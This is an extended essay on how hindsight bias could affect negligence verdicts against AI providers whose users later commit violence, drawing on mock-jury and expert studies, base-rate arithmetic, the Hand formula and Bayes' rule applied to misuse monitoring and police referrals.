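If the psychiatrists' verdicts really did hold steady, a likely reason is that they were comparing the care with a standard they already knew. A doctor can decide that a patient was riskier than they first thought and still recognise the assessment as ordinary and competent. The residents in Labine and Labine's study had no such standard, and neither will a juror in a case against an AI provider.

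Other studies of professionals have had conflicting results. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. They found hindsight bias in the novices but not in the professionals. Making people aware of the bias reduced it in the novices, whereas the judge's warning in the drawbridge trial did not reduce it. Only about 16 professionals were in each of the three conditions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect among them.

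Anaesthetists did much worse in a study by Robert Caplan and colleagues that Peters recounts. They reviewed 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, with the injury described as temporary to some reviewers and permanent to others. Ratings of appropriate care fell by 31% when the injury was permanent. Both versions ended badly, so the severity of the harm alone changed the experts' opinions of identical care. Not every study finds that severity matters, but if it does, a provider whose user killed eight people would be judged more harshly than one whose user wounded somebody.

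### Judges

Judges decide many questions that matter to AI providers, including whether a case reaches a jury. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) describes a test in which US federal magistrate judges read about a lawsuit and an appeal, then said which result of the appeal they would have thought most likely. Judges who had been told a result were more likely to say they would have predicted it. But they were predicting what a higher court would do, not deciding whether anyone had been careless.

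In an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* (2016), 84 German judges read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome rated the harm as more foreseeable and, because of that, found negligence more often. The judges were about 31 on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long career on the bench would reduce the bias.

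Oeberst and Goeckenjan found that knowing the outcome made people judge the harm that had happened as more foreseeable, but made no significant difference when they were asked whether some harm or other was foreseeable. The researchers suspected that this general question was too vague and that people who knew the outcome had understood it differently from those who didn't. The wording could still matter in an AI case. A juror asked "Could OpenAI have foreseen an attack on a school?" can use what happened at Tumbler Ridge much more directly than one asked "Was this user dangerous enough to report?"

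Rulings on police searches are the main evidence that judges can resist hindsight. Courts must judge a search by the facts the police had beforehand, whatever they then find. In a mock lawsuit over an allegedly illegal search, students and adults called for jury service sided more with the person searched when the police had found nothing, according to Kamin and Rachlinski's description of work by Jonathan Casper and colleagues. Judges, by contrast, ruled much the same way on probable cause, meaning enough grounds to search, whether or not they knew what the search had found, as Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich reported in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011).

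One possible reason is that judges rule on searches constantly and have a large body of precedent about which facts are enough to justify one. If so, the protection against hindsight bias might not carry over to a judge assessing AI monitoring for the first time. Oeberst and Goeckenjan called the earlier evidence on judges "sparse and mixed", and their own experiment added only one more result.

### The average effect and the recent replications

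Two meta-analyses found smaller effects than the drawbridge trial suggests. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable, which they called small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. A correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35, so the two analyses agree closely.

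A d of 0.39 means that if you picked at random one person who knew the outcome and one who didn't, the first would give the higher estimate about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome had no effect.

This modest shift can alter a fair number of verdicts. If people's readiness to find liability follows a bell curve and 24% of them would find it without knowing the outcome, as in the drawbridge study, a shift of 0.39 would raise that to about 38%. The increase is smaller than the one Kamin and Rachlinski found, to 57%, but it would change the verdict of about one person in seven. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, cited by Labine and Labine, estimated that between 18% and 27% of observers may change their decision when they know that an event occurred and the task is unfamiliar to them. Almost everyone would be unfamiliar with the task of deciding whether a stranger's conversations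 with a chatbot warranted a call to the police.

The meta-analyses disagree about whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found smaller effects among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, using newer studies, did not. They found that case histories and real events produced smaller effects than general-knowledge questions, which is a reason not to apply the overall average directly to lawsuits.

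Recent replications of Fischhoff's work with many more people have produced conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome and found a d of 0.60 with 890 participants. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and pooling all their comparisons gave a d of only 0.12. A register of replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper lists another failed attempt, by Pinto in 2024.

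The fact that people today feel less about the Gurkha war than a jury would about dead children doesn't explain the Brazilian failure, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Chen and colleagues had about twice as many participants as the Brazilian study, which gives their result more weight, but nobody has explained why the two results differ. The failures are a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the size of the bias. They are weaker evidence against the experiments on negligence, which used different materials and described harm to somebody.

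The best recent evidence on negligence itself comes from the philosophers Kneer and Skoczen. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, whose plans they published before collecting data. In the first, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

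People who read about the deaths rated a flood as more probable (d = 0.66) and thought more strongly that the farmer should have known of the risk (d = 0.61). The second judgment is the one about negligence, and the effect on it is about 50% larger than the average for hindsight bias. By the same rough calculation as before, an effect of this size would raise the drawbridge students' 24% to about 46%.

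Kneer and Skoczen also estimated how much of the effect of knowing about the deaths on blame and punishment passed through other judgments. The effect on blame passed almost entirely through probability and negligence. People who knew about the deaths thought the flood more likely, so they thought the farmer more careless and blamed her more. Knowing about the deaths had its largest effect on punishment (d = 1.18), and about two thirds of that effect did not pass through probability or negligence. The method relies on correlations between people's answers, so it can't prove the order in which they reasoned. But if the results are right, correcting jurors' estimates of probability would considerably reduce the bias in negligence verdicts, but would reduce it much less in awards of punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

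People can judge a decision more harshly after a bad outcome even when they know the exact risk. In an experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, which Peters describes, everyone learned that a heart operation killed 8% of patients. Those who read that the patient had survived rated the surgeon's decision to operate significantly better than those who read that the patient had died. This is outcome bias, because both groups were told the same risk.

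Kneer and Skoczen reported that the outcome affected judgments much less when the same person judged the lucky and the unlucky case side by side, and that the great majority of people then treated the two alike. This is good evidence that the difference in judgments is an error by people's own standards rather than a considered view that results matter. A jury in an AI case sees only the conversation that came before a killing, with no harmless one to compare it to.

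### Whether the effect would survive a real trial

Giroux, Coburn and colleagues reviewed the field in *Hindsight bias and law* and found that the bias affects medical malpractice, negligence, patents, criminal cases and forensic investigation. But almost all the participants in the experiments knew that nobody would pay damages because of their answer, and most read a page or two instead of hearing weeks of evidence.

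Peters thought the differences between experiments and real trials were important. Jurors take their task seriously, hear far more facts than an experiment supplies, must justify their votes to one another and deliberate as a group. In some experiments, people showed less bias when accuracy mattered to them. Peters argued that these features together might weaken the bias considerably, though he didn't claim that any one of them removes it. He wanted more research before lawmakers changed the rules in defendants' favour.

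The point about deliberation most needs testing, since Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that nobody then knew how discussion affects hindsight bias. Discussion might not reduce it much. A jury of twelve drawn from their trial group would start with about seven people for liability, and one drawn from the hearing group with about three. To remove the bias, discussion would have to bring the seven down to about three, even though all the jurors know about the flood and most don't notice how that knowledge affects them. Most civil cases also settle before trial, so the people who value them are usually lawyers and insurers, who know the outcome too and never deliberate as a jury.

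Peters also argued that other biases favour defendants. In a Delaware study of jurors who had heard injury claims against businesses, four out of five agreed that people are too quick to sue. In another study, defendants won 58% of the malpractice cases that an insurer's own consultants had labelled indefensible. Sympathy for doctors may explain part of that, and few jurors would probably feel the same way about OpenAI. Jurors are also unlikely to think that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who include bereaved families and a badly injured child, are looking for easy money.

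His other argument was that most victims of negligence never sue. In one Californian study, only about one in ten patients injured by negligence made a claim. If careless defendants usually pay nothing, a bias that makes the few who are sued pay too often may bring total payments closer to the harm caused, and removing only that bias could make things worse.

This is a good argument about incentives, and it may fit AI misuse well. People who lose their savings to a fraudster will seldom find out that the fraudster used a chatbot, but after a publicised killing the police and the press look for the chatbot logs. So the extra liability would fall on providers in the cases that became famous, whether or not they had been careless. A company might pay roughly the right total in damages and still lose a lawsuit in which its staff had done nothing wrong.

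A deeper objection is that the experiments show that people who know the outcome estimate risk differently from people who don't, but not whose estimates are more accurate. People may underestimate dangers that haven't yet happened, which Kamin and Rachlinski called a "foresight bias". A reviewer who has seen hundreds of violent fantasies come to nothing could easily take the next one too lightly. In that case a jury's higher estimate might be closer to the real risk. Kamin and Rachlinski answered that negligence law is supposed to require only the precautions that appeared reasonable beforehand, so a defendant who took them would still have reason to feel unfairly surprised by a finding of liability.

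### No test yet with an AI provider

None of these experiments involved an AI company, and there seems to be no published experiment that gives people the same chat logs and changes only whether the user went on to hurt someone.

The closest study examines how mock jurors divide fault, not how knowing the outcome changes their judgments. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues gave 199 Americans written cases of harm involving generative AI. In one, a scammer clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and uses it to fake her kidnapping. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.

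In the first round of the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI system. Much of that blame then moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. This is relevant to misuse cases, where a jury may have to divide fault between a provider and a killer. But harm occurred in every scenario, so no group judged the same conduct without knowing of any harm, and the results can't show whether hindsight made the company look more careless.

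The drawbridge experiment would be easy to adapt to AI providers. One group would read a flagged conversation as members of a provider's review team and decide whether to call the police. Another would read the same conversation as jurors, after an attack, and decide whether the provider was negligent for not calling. The experimenters would need real flagged conversations, including many whose users never hurt anyone, and only the providers have those.

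## Why can a conversation look like a clear warning only after the harm?

A juror in a misuse case reads the same words that the provider's reviewer read before the attack, but may be unable to see how anyone missed the danger. Knowing an outcome generally raises people's estimates of risk, as the mock trials showed, and a juror reading a chat log is especially prone to this error. The juror sees the log without the thousands of similar ones that surrounded it, and reads it looking for signs of an attack they already know happened. They will probably never hear about the people who wrote much the same things and hurt nobody.

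### The other conversations in the queue

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) asks why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each, and the Americans decoded the message in October. After the attack the message looked like a request for a bombing map, but until then it was one of many in which Tokyo asked its consulates about ships, including those at Manila and Panama. One army intelligence officer thought the interest in Honolulu was unusual, but others thought the five areas were meant to keep the reports short.

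Wohlstetter borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. Signals are evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around them. After the event, she wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear", because people know which disaster to connect it with and can ignore the rest. The noise in 1941 included good evidence that Japan would attack in Southeast Asia, which it did within hours of Pearl Harbor. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected that there was hardly any signal to find, since Japan never sent a message mentioning an attack on Pearl Harbor. Similarly, a chat log may contain a real warning that reviewers lost among thousands of others, or nothing that amounted to a warning until the user acted.

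A provider's reviewers have to spot real threats among other users' conversations about violence. OpenAI notes that users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, which the Canadian law professor Diab wrote after Tumbler Ridge, gives examples such as crime novels, role-played video games and people venting about their lives. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

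A reviewer who has read two hundred violent messages in a month and seen no harm follow will find the next one routine, whereas a juror has read only the killer's messages. But the number of harmless messages excuses the reviewer more than the company, because the company decides how many reviewers to hire.

### An ending that ties the lines together

Imagine a user who, over four months, asks a chatbot how long police take to reach a remote town, how schools lock their doors in an emergency and how to clean a second-hand rifle, and then asks for help with a story about a boy nobody notices. A hunter with a child at a rural school could ask for all of this, and so could a novelist. The four requests would look like research if the user published a novel, but if the user attacks a school, they look like stages of a plan, and each makes the others look more suspicious.

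Once people know how something ended, they tend to interpret earlier events to fit that outcome, a habit Fischhoff called creeping determinism. A long chat log makes this easy because a reader can find lines in several hundred pages to fit almost any ending.

OpenAI has written that, in conversations touching on self-harm or harm to others, signals can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". That is surely true of some dangerous users, and it is a good reason to look at more than one message at a time. But a log would also fit that description if someone reading it after the harm had pieced together a warning from unrelated remarks. The reader can't easily tell these cases apart, because the remarks seem connected in both.

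At trial, jurors also learn facts that the reviewer never had. According to Diab, police had made several mental-health calls to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned for their return. OpenAI knew only what she typed. Threat assessors normally consider a person's intent, capability, psychiatric or criminal history, and access to weapons. A juror who has heard about the seized firearms will read a remark about guns very differently from a reviewer who doesn't know whether the user has ever held one. To judge the reviewer fairly, the juror has to set aside the hospital stays and the firearms as well as the shooting.

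Sometimes the log is incomplete. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after a referral argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. If so, the investigators could not see what he was responding to, and he could seem to have raised a subject when he was answering a question about it. Readers who already believe he planned to kill his son are likely to fill the gaps in a way that fits that belief.

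### Searching for something you know is there

After diagnosing a cancer, doctors often go back to the patient's old X-rays, and often they can see the tumour there. John Muhm and colleagues (1983) reviewed earlier films of patients whose lung cancers had been detected by a screening programme at the Mayo Clinic. They could see about 90% of the tumours in the outer parts of the lungs. A plaintiff's lawyer could present that figure as proof that the radiologists had carelessly missed those tumours.

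A study of mammograms suggests that knowing the outcome makes earlier warning signs easier to see. Jennifer Harvey, Laurie Fajardo and Carol Innis (1993) collected earlier mammograms from 73 women whose breast cancer doctors later found. Radiologists who didn't know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases. When radiologists knew about the cancer and looked back for it, they saw signs in 75%. In about a third of the women, radiologists saw the signs only when they knew about the cancer.

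A fresh reader found 41% of the cancers without any help, so a radiologist who had passed those films as normal may well have been careless. Re-reading a log after an attack can also uncover real mistakes, even when hindsight helped the reviewer find them.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%, apparently because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Attackers are probably much rarer than one in a hundred in a provider's review queue. Someone who reads a killer's log in court already knows there is something to find, and so has less reason to stop looking early.

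Jurors may struggle to judge how the log would have looked to someone who did not know about the harm. Erin Harley, Keri Carlsen and Geoffrey Loftus (2004) tested a similar skill with photographs of celebrities. Participants watched a blurred face slowly sharpen until they recognised it. Later, when they already knew who it was, they estimated how blurred the picture had been when they recognised it, or at what point another person would. They overestimated how early people without their knowledge could recognise the face, and instructions to avoid the bias did not reduce it. The researchers suggested that a familiar face is easier to take in, and that people mistake this ease for clarity in the picture. They thought the finding could apply to malpractice suits over medical images.

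Chat logs differ from medical images in ways that help both plaintiffs and providers. A user can state a plan outright, and a jury needs no special training to understand a message that names a victim and a date. But the tumour was already there when the radiologist looked at the X-ray, whereas a user who fantasises about violence in June may not form an intention until December. Even the most careful reader could not have detected that intention in June.

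### The users nobody sues about

A negligence claim requires damage, so courts hear mostly about the attackers whom monitoring missed. Judging reviewers from these cases alone is misleading because it leaves out their correct decisions. When a reviewer rightly dismisses an alarming conversation, the user usually doesn't know that anyone read it. Even people whom a provider reports may never find out, since Cheon and colleagues found that none of the six companies they studied disclosed whether it notifies users after a referral.

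Companies can also choose which cases to publicize. OpenAI has claimed that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo found that the company supported this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The public therefore learns about arrests that followed referrals and massacres that happened without one, but almost nothing about flags that a reviewer closed and no harm followed, although these are likely to be the great majority.

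If providers face lawsuits only over users they failed to report, they have a reason to report even weak suspicions to the police, a practice known as defensive reporting.

### A worked example

The base rate of something is how common it is in the whole population, before considering any particular evidence. When the base rate of dangerous users is very low, most of the users flagged by even an excellent detector are false positives, meaning they are harmless.

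A hypothetical provider has 500 million users, 50 of whom will carry out an attack in the coming year. Its classifier flags 80% of the future attackers and 0.02% of everybody else. Human reviewers read all the flagged conversations and judge 75% of the attackers' conversations and 1% of the others to be serious.

| Group | Future attackers | Harmless users | Chance that a given member is an attacker |
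|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 499,999,950 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 40 | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| Kept after review | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Dismissed at review | 10 | 99,000 | 0.01% |

The classifier leaves 99.98% of harmless users alone, but the review queue still has 2,500 harmless people for each attacker. Good reviewers raise the chance that a flagged person is an attacker from 0.04% to 2.9%, so about 97 of every 100 people they keep flagged would never have attacked anyone.

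The Hand formula gives a threshold for when a referral is worthwhile. Suppose each referral costs $50,000, counting staff and police time and the average harm to innocent people who have to explain themselves to detectives. Suppose too that an attack causes a loss of $100 million, and that the police avert it in 20% of the cases where an actual attacker is reported. Reporting an actual attacker is then worth $20 million on average, so a referral is worthwhile if the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds $50,000 divided by $20 million, or 0.25% (one in 400).

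At the flag stage the chance is 0.04%, so a referral to the police costs $50,000 and has an expected benefit of only about $8,000. A careful provider would not make it. After review the chance rises to 2.9% and the expected benefit to about $580,000, so a careful provider would call the police.

A juror who knows about the attack might believe that a flag meant a 10% chance of violence. The juror would then value a referral at $2 million and wrongly conclude that the provider should have made one based on the flag alone. Using the same 10% for a conversation that reviewers had judged serious, the juror would correctly conclude that the provider should have called the police. The juror overestimates the risk both times, but by the later stage the true probability was already above the 0.25% threshold for a referral, so the exaggeration doesn't change the answer. Hindsight distorts the verdict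 most when the true probability is below the threshold.

Hindsight bias of ordinary size would not lead a juror to a 10% estimate from a flag. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome doubled the odds on average, which would raise 0.04% only to 0.08%, still too low to justify a referral. The juror must also have ignored the base rate, which people do easily even without knowing an outcome. In a problem that the physician David Eddy described in 1982, most doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at about 75%, when the figures they were given implied about 8%. A jury that knows about the attack could make both errors.

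However, a plaintiff's lawyer can argue that somebody should have read the flag without arguing that the provider should have reported every flag. In the example, reviewing all 100,040 flags leads to 30 referrals of real attackers, worth $600 million, and the 1,030 referrals together cost about $52 million. After subtracting that cost, reading a flag is worth almost $5,500 on average, which is surely more than it costs to read one. A provider that left its flags unread would therefore be negligent under the Hand formula even if the true probabilities were used, without hindsight bias. It might still escape liability for lack of causation, since in the example the police avert only one attack in five.

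The averages also cover different kinds of conversations, from bad jokes to messages that name a person and a place. A feature would have to be a little over six times as common among flagged attackers as among other flagged users to raise the chance at the flag stage from 0.04% to 0.25%. A named victim might well meet that threshold. A general remark about hating everyone probably doesn't, although after a massacre it will seem to.

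Michael Geist, another Canadian law professor, wrote in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that in hindsight a report to the police would have been more beneficial than a ban, but that people should judge OpenAI on its processes and whether it followed them. That standard is based on decisions the company made before the attack. But a company can faithfully follow a bad process. In the example, a provider that referred users only when it saw at least a 10% chance of violence could dismiss almost everyone its reviewers had kept, and it would be careless each time despite following its rules.

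### Two inputs that could change the answer

After review, the benefit of a referral is more than ten times its cost. That result depends heavily on the number of attackers among the users and the chance that the police would stop an attack after a referral, and no one knows either figure. Diab's account of Tumbler Ridge is discouraging about the second, because the police already knew the shooter and had taken guns from her home. The table shows the result after review if either or both figures are ten times lower.

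| Change to the example | Chance after review | Chance needed to justify a referral | Expected benefit of a $50,000 referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 0.25% | $580,000 |
| 5 attackers, not 50 | 0.30% | 0.25% | $60,000 |
| Police avert 2% of attacks, not 20% | 2.9% | 2.5% | $58,000 |
| Both changes | 0.30% | 2.5% | $6,000 |

Either change alone makes the decision a close one. With both, a careful provider would not refer even the users its reviewers had kept. The juror who believes the chance is 10% would demand a referral in all four rows, and would now be wrong about the decision after review as well as the one before it.

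A lower cost per referral would justify reporting more users. At $5,000, the original figures would justify reporting all 100,040 flagged users, including 100,000 harmless ones. Setting the cost that low assumes that a police visit does the average innocent person very little harm.

### What the published figures show

OpenAI made at least 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of roughly 800 or more a year. That this is close to the 1,030 in the example is a coincidence, and it doesn't show how many of the people OpenAI reported were dangerous. Rijo noted that the company did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not give the number of flags. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Christakis, who found that companies mostly do not disclose the volumes and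 error rates of their police referrals.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with two or three police referrals a day in the following quarter. The difference is partly due to the law, which requires American providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, whether or not any harm is imminent. No comparable federal rule governs when they must report a threat.

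Reporting an abusive image also differs from identifying a violent user. The image already exists, and software can often match it to a known file. To identify a violent user, as Diab points out in discussing Canadian reporting duties, a company has to interpret language and predict behaviour. The 126,597 reports are therefore poor evidence that the company could have made one more telephone call, though a jury that heard the number might wonder why it didn't.

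Governments made only 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the same six months, far fewer than the referrals OpenAI chose to make in the next three months. Whether the police hear about a dangerous user in time therefore depends mainly on the company's own judgment.

### How well people predict violence

Clinicians find violence hard to predict even after meeting the patient. Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner (1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not worried them. The clinicians did better than chance, but they wrongly expected violence from many patients and failed to expect it from many others who were violent.

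Formal checklists do not solve the problem. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined studies of risk assessment tools covering 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools designed to predict violence, 41% went on to commit it. The tools flagged about 92% of the people who became violent, but also about 64% of those who did not.

These results look good only because violence was common in the groups studied. Across all the samples, roughly a quarter of the people offended again. Applied to the 500 million users in the example, a tool with the same accuracy would catch 46 of the 50 attackers but also flag about 320 million harmless people. The invented classifier is far more selective, flagging one harmless user in 5,000. If a real classifier is less accurate than that, the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is lower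 than 0.04%.

Unlike a psychiatrist, a provider's reviewers cannot question the user, examine a medical file or call a relative. But people tell a chatbot things they would hide from a psychiatrist, sometimes every day for months. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well chat records predict violence, so it is unclear which of these differences matters more.

Even with its own data, a provider would struggle to measure how often alarming conversations lead to attacks. It usually learns that it dismissed a future attacker only if the attack makes the news and somebody matches the name to an account. When it reports a user and the police step in, nobody can observe what the user would have done otherwise.

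### The arrest in Florida

An arrest in September 2026 shows that it may be hard to tell from a referral whether it was right. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her statements were severe enough to be sent to human reviewers. The reviewers reported her, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September she faced a felony charge, with an arraignment set for 2 November.

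The two messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, so a careful reader had grounds for alarm without knowing what would happen. If Anthropic's reviewers had dismissed them and she had attacked the office, a jury would have been right to treat the messages as a warning, and would have needed little hindsight to do so.

No one yet knows whether she would have attacked anyone. The sheriff said she later told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". The Florida statute covers written threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so a conviction would establish that she made a threat, not that she would have carried it out. An arrest is also an outcome, and it can affect how people read a log much as an attack does, because they may take it as proof of the danger. If the reviewers had closed the case and nothing had happened, no newspaper would have printed her messages.

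An earlier Florida case raises the same doubt, even though the messages were more explicit. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) described a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded where she spent her time and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring.

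His lawyer later said that he owned no guns. Before the arrest, a reviewer had to allow that the man's claim about the guns might be true or might be a boast. If he had killed her, hardly anyone reading the log would have asked whether it was a boast.

The cost of a referral should include mistakes of this kind. Cheon and colleagues point out that once a conversation reaches prosecutors, its use shifts from preventing harm to punishing the user, and they argue that using it to punish needs its own justification. A person who wrote something terrible to a chatbot but would never have acted on it can end up with a criminal record. The $50,000 in the worked example is an average over people who never hear from the police again and people who end up with a record this way.

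### Whether jurors weigh costs against risks

Jurors are unlikely to do the arithmetic above, because judges generally don't give them the Hand formula. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger tested how lay people decide whether conduct is reasonable. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases that stated the formula's burden, probability and loss (B, P and L) in plain language, then judged whether the defendant had acted unreasonably.

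Participants weighed costs against risks to some extent, since they judged the defendant more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected loss (B < P × L). But a higher expected loss made the conduct look more unreasonable whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and the probability of harm (P) had the most influence. Jaeger found this pattern in cases of property damage and injury, with individual and corporate defendants. It persisted even when participants learned exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

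Jaeger connects the extra weight to a rival theory of negligence based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy. On this view, people wrong others when they expose them to a significant risk without their consent, and the burden of avoiding the risk matters little or, in the strictest versions, not at all. The theory fits a factory that endangers its neighbours better than it fits misuse monitoring, because much of the burden of a stricter monitoring rule falls on harmless users, who would be exposed to the risk of a police visit without their consent.

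If jurors respond to P in this way, an inflated P makes the precaution look worth its cost, and it makes the provider's conduct look worse even to jurors who have already decided that the precaution was too expensive. An expert witness who explained the figures to the jury would probably help less than the provider hoped, since Jaeger's participants kept giving P extra weight after they had seen the answer.

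The same habit of looking mainly at P could protect a careless provider. In the worked example, a reviewed user has a 2.9% chance of being an attacker, and the Hand formula clearly requires a referral because the loss is so large. A juror may still think 2.9% is a small risk and excuse the company for staying silent. However, Jaeger's participants were given P, whereas in a real trial the parties would dispute it.

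## Can the harm itself be evidence that monitoring was poor?

A juror who hears that a provider missed a killer may conclude, from that fact alone, that its monitoring was probably worse than she had assumed. This can be sound reasoning. If careful monitoring catches attackers whom careless monitoring misses, a miss is more likely when monitoring is careless, so it is some evidence of carelessness. Some of what psychologists record as hindsight bias may therefore be justified.

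### Bayes' rule and a missed attacker

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose 1,000 providers each have one future attacker among their users. Monitoring is adequate at 900 of them and misses 20% of attackers. At the other 100 it is poor and misses 80%. The providers with adequate monitoring miss 180 attackers and those with poor monitoring miss 80, so a miss raises the chance that a provider's monitoring was poor from 10% to 31% (80 of 260). If adequate monitoring missed only 5% of attackers and poor monitoring missed 90%, the misses would number 45 and 90, and the chance would rise to 67%.

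| Adequate monitoring misses | Poor monitoring misses | Likelihood ratio | Chance of poor monitoring after a miss, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 31% | 80% |
| 5% | 90% | 18 | 67% | 95% |
| 40% | 100% | 2.5 | 22% | 71% |

A miss is stronger evidence of poor monitoring when careful monitoring rarely misses. A provider that advertises near-perfect detection therefore gives jurors a reason to suspect poor monitoring when detection fails. The last row uses the miss rate of the careful provider in the earlier base-rate example, which let 20 of 50 attackers through. Even if poor monitoring caught nobody, a miss would raise a juror's estimate of the chance of poor monitoring from 10% to only 22%. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. For a juror who started from 10%, a miss alone would be enough only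 in the second row, though nobody knows the real miss rates.

A juror's starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, thought that jurors should ideally start at even odds. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, would instead let them start from their own sense of how common carelessness is. Even odds aren't neutral, because they assume that half of all providers monitor badly. Whichever starting point a juror chooses, she should count the harm only once. If she starts from the belief that companies sued after a massacre are usually careless, she has already counted the massacre and shouldn't use it again as evidence of poor monitoring.

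Jurors don't need to do algebra to reason this way. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, Posner (1999) used Bayes' rule to test whether rules of evidence make sense, but he thought teaching it to jurors would cause "endless confusion".

The example also assumes that each provider has only one attacker, and dropping that assumption favours large providers. A provider with 50 attackers among its users would miss about 10 with adequate monitoring and about 40 with poor monitoring. Victims could sue in either case, so one lawsuit is almost no evidence of whether the monitoring was adequate. The number of missed attackers would be good evidence, if anyone could count them.

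The calculation does work for the handling of a single account. Suppose staff mishandle one in ten attackers' accounts, and attackers go undetected 80% of the time when their accounts are mishandled and 20% of the time when they are handled properly. Then about 31% of the undetected attackers had mishandled accounts, regardless of how many attackers there were. A juror therefore has better grounds for suspecting that somebody mishandled this account than for deciding that the company's whole system is bad.

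### What the provider may have known

In *Decomposing Hindsight Bias*, Kelman, Fallas and Folger (1998) distinguished three effects of learning an outcome. People raise their estimate of how likely it was, believe they would have given that higher estimate beforehand, and think others unreasonable for not having given it. In their experiments, people did not revise their estimate of the outcome's likelihood when they could easily calculate the true odds, but they did when they couldn't, or when they learned that a hidden feature of the situation had produced the outcome. Because an outcome can reveal a hidden feature, Kelman and colleagues concluded that raising the estimate may often be rational.

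Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that it can be rational to blame someone else for not foreseeing an outcome if that person was in a position to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to say what they knew. Both conditions often hold for a company defending a lawsuit.

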